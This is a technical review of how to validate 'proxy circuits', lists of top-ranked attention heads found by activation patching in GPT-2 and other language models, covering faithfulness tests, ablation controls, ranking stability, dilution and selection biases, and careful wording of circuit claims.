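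Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. Across pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87, but much of that came from pairs that were nearly identical or nearly unrelated. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") with one for naming a country from its capital. The two circuits shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 61% on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 20% on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on the other task.

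They also compared circuits built from real patching scores with circuits built from the gradient estimates of EAP and of EAP-IG, a refinement they introduced in this paper.

| Task in GPT-2 Small | Patching compared with gradient estimates |
|---|---|
| IOI | Patching soon passed 80%; EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% with logit difference |
| Gender bias | Patching did better up to 500 connections; both gradient methods still passed 80% |
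| Greater-than | No clear advantage for patching; EAP was about 10 points behind EAP-IG in small circuits |
| Country from capital | No clear advantage for patching; EAP was at least 20 points behind EAP-IG |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP failed until 1,000 connections; the other methods did not |
| Word category | EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 connections; patching did not |

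Patching was clearly better for IOI, the task that most proxy studies are likely to use. It was not the best method on every task, partly because it scores each connection separately and so misses interactions. Hanna and colleagues also warn that the best result on word categories may have come from leaving out components that hurt performance. In GPT-2 XL, they tested only the gradient methods because patching every connection took too much compute. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP there on 100 examples per task, but this does not show whether patching would have done better.

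### Reporting how the faithfulness test works

A faithfulness score has little meaning without the procedure behind it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Whole heads, a head's separate inputs, or single neurons |
| What to replace | A part's entire output, one connection, or one complete path |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
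| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit's description |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Where to intervene | On the circuit, or on everything else |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. The difference between a score of 85% in one study and 70% in another may therefore come from the tests as much as from the circuits.

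Later work has mostly documented this problem rather than solved it. Seth and colleagues reported separate scores for corrupted values and zero ablation, and the two often differed widely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined which connections researchers preserve when they test a circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections the discovery algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

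Makou and colleagues recommend the edge-level test, but a proxy circuit has no list of connections to test. Keeping its heads intact resembles source-level evaluation, so even a high score is not evidence of how the heads are connected. The best available option is to report the score under at least two replacement values, such as averages and corrupted activations, and to state all six choices.

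### Removing the proxy

The third test reverses the second by disabling the k heads and leaving the rest of the model running. If the model can no longer do the task, it needs at least some of these heads. If it still can, other heads can do the same work, either all the time or only once the proxy is disabled. Conditional co-ablation can help find these other heads.

Success at joint patching does not guarantee that ablating a single head will have much effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* ablated single heads in five models, after searching 40 to 50 heads in each for the one that mattered most. In four of the models, removing that head reduced flips by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head. The paper concludes that no single head is necessary, even though patching eight heads together could reverse most flips in three of the patched models.

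The exception was OLMo-2-7B, where removing head 18.19 reduced flips from 58% to 48%. Accuracy on questions without a hint also fell from 100% to 83%, so some of the effect was probably general damage. A study of XL should therefore test the model on ordinary text as well as the task, and compare the damage with what removing random heads in the same layers causes.

### Statistical tests for circuits

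Shi and colleagues turned these ideas into formal tests. The three that the IOI circuit failed describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit may outscore the full model on anything from 40% to 60% of prompts, a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence:** the test measures how strongly the scores without the circuit depend on the full model's scores, then shuffles one set many times to see how much dependence chance would produce.
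- **Minimality:** the test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections and records the change. Removing a real connection should usually have a larger effect.

The published circuits did badly:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits, built into the model by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
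| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The caption of the paper's own table of results reverses the meaning of its ticks and crosses, but the text confirms these verdicts.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt therefore fails, though it may still be useful. A circuit can also pass despite scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. With very few prompts, a researcher may lack the evidence to reject a bad circuit, because these tests treat the circuit as ideal until the data show otherwise.

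Two more flexible tests suit proxies better because they assume a circuit fails unless the evidence shows otherwise. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits. The partial necessity test requires that removing the circuit do more damage than removing random ones. Both tests adapt easily to sets of heads and can reuse the 29 layer-matched controls from the first test, with the significance level fixed in advance.

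### Repeating the ranking

The fourth test is to rank the heads again with different prompts, a different corruption or a different metric. Each repetition takes as many runs as the original sweep, though attribution patching can give a preliminary ranking with far less compute.

The simplest measure of change is the number of heads that two lists share. Two unrelated lists of k heads from a model with H heads share k²/H heads on average. For k = 20, this is 2.8 heads in GPT-2 Small but only 0.33 in XL. Sharing even a few heads in XL is therefore better than chance, but a study should aim for much more overlap than that.

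Counting shared heads ignores their order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* also uses rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. Leaving out a negligible final term, the formula is:

overlap = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · (heads shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The sum runs over every depth d, starting at 1. With p = 0.9, the top ten ranks account for about 86% of the weight. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.1. The paper compared rankings across prompts with one, two, four and ten examples. For the heads it calls symbolic induction heads, rankings from adjacent example counts in Gemma-2-2B scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

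The choice of k can make a ranking look less stable than it is. In Qwen3-4B, only one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five for every number of examples, but four stayed in the top ten. Much of the change came from the leading heads changing order, so it helps to compare lists at more than one cut-off.

### When different lists reflect one mechanism

Even a large change in the list may not mean that the model works differently. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They ran the ACDC algorithm three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

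The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands gave no reliable sign of different computations. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits, so each run seems to have found one of several that worked equally well.

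Makou and colleagues found no difference, so they tested whether their method could detect one. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different groups of components. The method detected the difference in all six models where direct ablations had confirmed this separation. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement matched the main result. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or specialization by token position, which the circuits did not record.

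In practice, it helps to test each list on the other list's prompts. If two proxies of the same size are about equally faithful on both sets of prompts, the difference between them is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Equal size matters because a larger list may succeed just by covering more of the model, as the word-category circuit probably did.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* chose heads using three types of hint and tested whether they transferred to a fourth. The heads reversed 60% to 98% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1% to 6% for random heads. The result did not extend to open-ended questions, where patching the circuit reversed 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama. The best random set in Llama reversed 5%.

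Head lists from different corruptions can differ because they capture different parts of one circuit, as they did for IOI in GPT-2 Small, and each may fail when tested alone. If the combined list is much more faithful than either list alone, and also more faithful than other lists of its size, the two probably complement each other.

### Tracing connections and roles

The fifth test uses path patching to find out how the remaining heads affect one another. Twenty heads in 20 different layers form 190 pairs, with three possible connections per pair. With 200 prompt pairs and two new runs per measurement, testing all 570 connections takes at most 228,000 runs. This takes less compute than another full ranking, but a researcher then has to interpret the results and check each proposed role.

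Tests of connections between heads need random controls too. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tested whether readers act through writers in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the writers were held at their values from the prompt with the hint. Fixing the writers also weakened the effect of patching three random heads from the circuit's layers, from 10 reversed flips to three. The writers evidently pass on signals from many heads, so the paper concludes that the route through the writers isn't specific to the readers.

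Attention patterns can mislead in a similar way. The same paper identified readers by how often they attended most to the letter of the suggested option. On some prompts with no hint, readers in two models still did this 22% to 47% of the time when the model chose that letter, compared with 4% when it answered correctly. Some of their attention therefore reflects the answer the model is about to give rather than the hint. Labeling a head's role requires an intervention, such as changing the information the head should read and checking that its output changes as expected.

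| Test | Passing result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch all k heads together | The set closes most of the gap on new prompts and beats all 29 layer-matched random sets | Earlier heads that supply the signal may be missing |
| Use a shuffled donor | The effect survives a change of words | Which heads produced the information |
| Disable everything outside the proxy | Performance stays close to the full model's under at least two replacement values | Backup routes, heads that hurt performance, and the connections between heads |
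| Disable the proxy | The task suffers far more than after removing random heads, while ordinary text barely changes | The proxy may contain only one essential stage of the circuit |
| Repeat the ranking | Most heads recur, or lists of equal size work on each other's prompts | Untested conditions, and heads that single-head patching always misses |
| Path-patch among the heads | Blocking a connection stops the effect of the proxy heads much more than that of random heads | Routes through MLPs and through heads outside the proxy |

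## How an untested proxy distorts a study's conclusions

Some studies compare a model's circuit heads with its other heads, for example to test whether compression removes circuit heads more often or further training changes them more. When the list of circuit heads comes from a proxy, it includes some heads that don't belong to the circuit and misses some that do, so both groups are mixed. The comparison can then understate a real difference, or show one that has nothing to do with the circuit.

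### How mixing shrinks a difference

Let p be the share of heads in the proxy that belong to the true circuit, and q the share of heads outside the proxy that do. Suppose some property averages C in the true circuit heads and N in all other heads. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to that property, the two group averages are:

inside the proxy = pC + (1 − p)N

outside the proxy = qC + (1 − q)N

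Subtracting the second from the first gives:

observed difference = (p − q) · (C − N)

The assumption is that the circuit heads the proxy finds have the same average as those it misses, and that the heads it wrongly includes have the same average as those it rightly leaves out.

The table applies the formula to a 20-head proxy with p = 0.8, so 16 of the 20 heads belong to the circuit. It assumes that the circuit contains 18% of the heads in every model, which is the published share for Small (26 of 144), but the real share in the larger models is unknown.

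| Model | True circuit heads | q | p − q | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 26 | 10/124 = 0.08 | 0.72 | 62% |
| Medium | 69 | 53/364 = 0.15 | 0.65 | 23% |
| Large | 130 | 114/700 = 0.16 | 0.64 | 12% |
| XL | 217 | 201/1,180 = 0.17 | 0.63 | 7% |

A true difference of 10 units in every model would appear as 7.2 in Small and 6.3 in XL. This decline comes entirely from keeping k at 20. The decline is much steeper if the study uses the published circuit in Small and proxies in the other models. If the published circuit is correct, the observed differences are then 10 in Small, 6.5 in Medium, 6.4 in Large and 6.3 in XL, and a reader could easily conclude that circuit heads stand out less in larger models.

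Writing s for the share of all heads that belong to the circuit, and f for the share that the proxy includes, the same factor is:

p − q = (p − s) / (1 − f)

If the proxy is no better than a random list, p equals s and the difference disappears. With k fixed, f shrinks as models grow, which lowers the factor. Selecting a fixed share of heads keeps the factor constant only if p and s also stay constant. If XL's circuit had 26 heads, like Small's, XL's factor would be 0.79 and the false trend would be upward.

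Low recall shrinks the difference less here than low precision does. The XL proxy misses 93% of the circuit, yet the observed difference is still 63% of the true one because the missed heads are spread among 1,180 others. If only half the proxy's heads were in the circuit, it would be 32%. We therefore can't correct the result without knowing the proxy's precision, p. An observed difference of 6.3 in XL would imply a true difference of 8.6 if p were 0.9 and 19.4 if p were 0.5, and we can't determine which is closer from the precision measured in Small.

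The label on the comparison group can hide the problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* draws its "random non-circuit heads" from heads without significant patching effects. Patching did not detect these heads, but some could still belong to the circuit.

A fixed k also suits some models better than others. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared an ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained to use sparser attention. Explaining 90% of the behaviour on a copying task took 61 heads in the ordinary model and nine in the sparse one. A list of the top 20 heads would therefore omit at least 41 of the heads needed for the ordinary model and include at least 11 unnecessary ones for the sparse model.

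The lists that Merullo and colleagues published for IOI and Colored Objects overlap less in larger models. This could mean that the two circuits grow more separate, but it could also reflect how the lists were made. The Medium lists come from three stages of path patching, while the Large and XL lists come from only one, and a list of ten heads covers a smaller share of the heads in XL than in Large.

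### When the errors depend on layer

Patching misses heads in a systematic way. When *Same behavior, different mechanism* ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small at the last token, the top 14 all came from layers 6 to 10. Their average layer is 8.7, compared with 5.2 for the other 130 heads. If some property rose by one unit per layer and had no connection with the task, the proxy heads would still score 3.6 units higher than the rest on average.

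The published 26 heads would also score 2.2 units higher than the other heads, because their average layer is 7.3 and that of the others is 5.1. The proxy makes this bias worse, but a study should allow for layer even when it has a good reference circuit.

Weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a head's weights, is one property that may vary with depth. Redundancy is harder to study with a proxy because it also affects which heads patching finds. Noising gives a head a low score when other heads compensate for its loss, so a proxy based on noising can make a circuit look less redundant than it is. Denoising ranks the name movers first, and these have backups, so a proxy based on denoising can make the circuit look more redundant than it is.

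Switching to another ranking method may not help. *Beyond Patching* (2026) tested a gradient-based method called SCA against the published IOI heads. The name movers had an average rank of 2.3 and the S-inhibition heads 5.8, which the paper attributes partly to the method's emphasis on middle and late layers. Attribution patching can also rank early heads too low. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), head 4.11 ranked 7th under activation patching but 27th under attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Activation patching can therefore find early heads too. The paper calls its top 20 activation-patching heads "ground truth", although they are also a proxy circuit.

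The bias can also be towards early layers. Venkatesh lists the five heads that contribute most to IOI in each model. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, all five are in layer 0, while in Pythia 1.4B they range from layer 0 to layer 23. Qwen's heads share keys and values, so one ablation disables several heads in the same layer. GPT-2's heads don't, but the difference between Qwen and Pythia is a good reason to report which layers a proxy's heads are in rather than assume it.

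Even the size of the list can change where a circuit seems to be. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 gave a usable circuit. By a count from the paper's table, 74% of the circuits in the smallest size class were mainly in late layers, while 84% in the largest class were mainly in early ones. These circuits consist of connections and include MLPs, and one metric accounts for about half of them, so the percentages don't apply directly to a list of heads. Size was also not the only cause, because even among circuits of the same size, two analyses disagreed about the main layers 27% of the time.

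Comparing each proxy head with other heads in its own layer removes the layer effect but can increase dilution. Six of the 12 heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small belong to the published circuit. If a proxy includes three of them and no wrong heads from that layer, three of the nine remaining heads are also circuit heads, so q is 0.33 and the comparison would show only two-thirds of the true difference.

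### Selecting heads by effect and then reporting the effect

If a study labels the heads with the largest patching effects "circuit heads" and then reports that they affect the output more than other heads, the finding is circular, because the study chose them for their effect on the output.

Chance also inflates the reported effect. If no head had any real effect and the measurement errors were normally distributed, the top 20 heads would still average about 1.6 standard deviations above zero in Small and 2.5 in XL. A fixed k can therefore produce a false increase in effect with model size, as well as the false decrease from dilution. Statisticians call using the same data to select heads and measure their effect double dipping. *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022), a survey, warns that using the same data to find a causal structure and estimate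 its effects can bias the estimates and invalidate their confidence intervals.

Measuring the effects on new prompts removes the chance component, but it doesn't make the comparison much more informative, because heads that really have large patching effects will have them on new prompts too. The result becomes more interesting if the study measures something the selection didn't guarantee, such as how much of the gap the heads jointly close.

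In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studies whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the hint that led to the answer. Eftekharizadeh sets a stricter rule of never choosing where to intervene by looking at where the intervention works. Instead, he or she picks each site by another criterion on one set of examples, fixes the choice, and runs the test once on a separate set.

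Ordinary random controls may be too weak. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with R² = 0.95 and had the largest effect in the study, clearly larger than that of random directions with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with the hint labels scrambled. The resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the hint's identity.

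A similar control for a proxy would be a second list of k heads, chosen by the same ranking method on an unrelated task. Both lists would reflect the method's bias toward certain layers and generally important heads. If the second list did nearly as well as the proxy, we would learn little about the task from the result.

Another way to avoid circularity is to select heads without using their effects. In models without published labels, Gong and colleagues ran repeated sequences of random tokens and chose heads by where each head attended. Their models include GPT-2 Medium and Large. However, selecting heads by attention can identify the wrong ones, as it did in Pythia 1B.

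### What 46% accuracy means after pruning

Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied how pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) affects the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They suggest repeating the work in Medium or Large, where a proxy might have to replace the 26 heads published for Small. Their results in Small show how much this substitution could affect a study's conclusions.

One set of experiments removed the heads with the smallest query weights. Removing 30% of all heads, about 43, took out 10 of the 26 circuit heads. Removing the same number at random would take out about eight on average, so there is little evidence that this method targets the circuit as a whole.

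Removing 50% of the model's heads eliminated all 13 name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers. The chance of a random half including all 13 is about 1 in 15,000. Using only these output-facing heads as a proxy would therefore make it seem that pruning by weight size destroys the circuit, although the circuit's early heads fared much better. The 13 heads may have been removed because of their role in the task, or because query weights are small throughout the late layers. Comparing them with other heads in the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

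The pruned model scored 45.7% on IOI with half its heads removed and 47.9% with 70% removed, compared with 94.8% for the original model. If accuracy is the two-name measure, as seems likely, guessing gives 50%, so none of the ability survived, rather than about half. The mean logit differences, −0.199 and −0.113, are consistent with this. If accuracy had meant choosing the right name from the whole vocabulary, 46% would have been impressive.

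With the stated sample of 300 sentences, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so neither score is clearly different from guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also call the predictions near chance. Yet they write that the remaining parts of the model favour the right name on most sentences, which contradicts both the accuracies and the negative logit differences.

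The random control is also easy to misread. Removing heads at random left accuracies of 31.0% and 41.6%, lower than after removing the smallest ones, but this doesn't mean the output-facing heads are unimportant. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that random pruning damages the early heads but leaves some name movers working, which then copy the wrong name. A score of 31% reflects a preference for the wrong answer, while 46% reflects almost no preference.

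The experiment also doesn't isolate the circuit, although the paper describes this kind of pruning as "close to surgical". Removing half the heads means removing 72, and at least 46 of those are outside the published circuit, so the failure can't be attributed to the circuit heads alone.

### Two models with almost no top heads in common

Comparing lists between models raises a further problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs. Each model had 1,024 heads, slightly fewer than GPT-2 XL. Training forced 75% of the weights to be zero in the sparse version but not in the dense one. Both averaged over 93% accuracy on the standard test problems.

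For nine kinds of proof, Sheng and Fu ablated and patched every head and took the ten with the largest effects. They compared the lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The average overlap between the dense and sparse models was 0.00585 for both ablation and patching, compared with about 0.00534 for random lists. One shared head in one of the nine kinds of proof would produce the observed average (1/19 ÷ 9).

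A mismatch between the two models' lists of top-ranked heads is not strong evidence that the models work differently. As with the retrained copies of GPT-2 Small, head numbers may not correspond, so the models could use the same kinds of heads in the same layers and still have unrelated lists.

The conclusion also changes with the ranking method. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from both models and ranked heads by how many circuit connections passed through them. They also compared groups of connections directly. These comparisons used models from a different training seed than the ablation and patching experiments. The figures below cover only problems that both models solved.

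| What the top ten contains | Overlap between dense and sparse | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with the largest ablation or patching effects | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Heads with the most connections, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Heads with the most connections, ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.126 or 0.155 |

The drop from 0.666 to 0.028 comes only from how ties were broken. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the default rule picked them in numerical order in both models. The same rule gave overlaps as high as 0.95 between models trained from different random seeds, where matching head numbers should mean very little.

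The conclusion for the last row depends on the baseline. The overlap of 0.163 is significantly higher than the overlap for groups drawn with equal probability (p = 0.04), but not significantly higher than the overlap when draws favour high-scoring groups (p = 0.32). Two researchers using the same circuits could therefore disagree about whether the circuits share a structure.

Patching effects are continuous, so ties are less likely, but sampling noise can reorder heads whose effects are close. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from the same model can overlap little when researchers resample the data. A study that compares two models should therefore first rank the heads of one model twice, using different prompts, and compare the results. If those two rankings disagree, a disagreement between models is hard to interpret.

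### Where a partial list is enough

These problems matter most when a study draws conclusions about the whole circuit. A partial list can work well as a source of candidate heads, because the next experiment will test each one. Testing a wrong head wastes some time, and a missing head matters only if researchers treat the list as complete.

*From Correlation to Cause* uses patching to decide where in the model to look for interpretable features. Its four heads are a reasonable starting point for that search, even though they are far from the whole circuit.

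A short list can also cover several stages of a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC algorithm, found nine heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small. All nine are in the published circuit, where they make up only 35% of the heads, and they include previous token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The paper reports that these nine are sufficient for the task. ACDC doesn't rank heads, so this result is evidence for partial lists but not for top-k patching.

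Choosing where to intervene doesn't require a complete list of heads either. To change a model's answer, it is enough to find a few heads that do so reliably, such as the eight that reversed most hint-driven answers in three of the models in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. But a head's measured effect doesn't establish whether it is the best place to intervene. *ObserverBench* (2026) treats predicting an ablation's effect and choosing which heads to ablate as separate problems in its experiments on GPT-2 Small's IOI heads.

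### Wording the claim

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers who use causal language must disclose the assumptions behind it. For a proxy, the main assumption is that the top-ranked heads represent the whole circuit. Sheng and Fu also recommend that researchers report the selection rule, the threshold, how they handled ties, and the random baseline.

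The safest wording describes what the study measured and keeps the word "circuit" for claims that it tested. The examples below are invented.

| What the study did | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked every head by patching | "These 20 heads had the largest single-head effects on IOI in GPT-2 XL when we swapped the repeated name." | "These 20 heads are the IOI circuit in GPT-2 XL." |
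| Patched the 20 heads together on new prompts | "Together, these heads closed 85% of the gap." | "The other 1,180 heads play no part in the task." |
| Compared weight norms within layers | "Top-ranked heads had smaller weights than other heads in the same layers." | "Circuit heads have smaller weights." |
| Used k = 20 in all four models | "The top 20 heads differed less from the rest in XL than in Small." | "Circuits become less distinct as models grow." |
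| Compared top-ten lists for two tasks | "The two lists had no heads in common." | "The two tasks use different circuits." |
| Removed the heads and measured 46% accuracy on a two-name choice | "Without these heads, the model no longer preferred the right name." | "The model kept about half its ability." |
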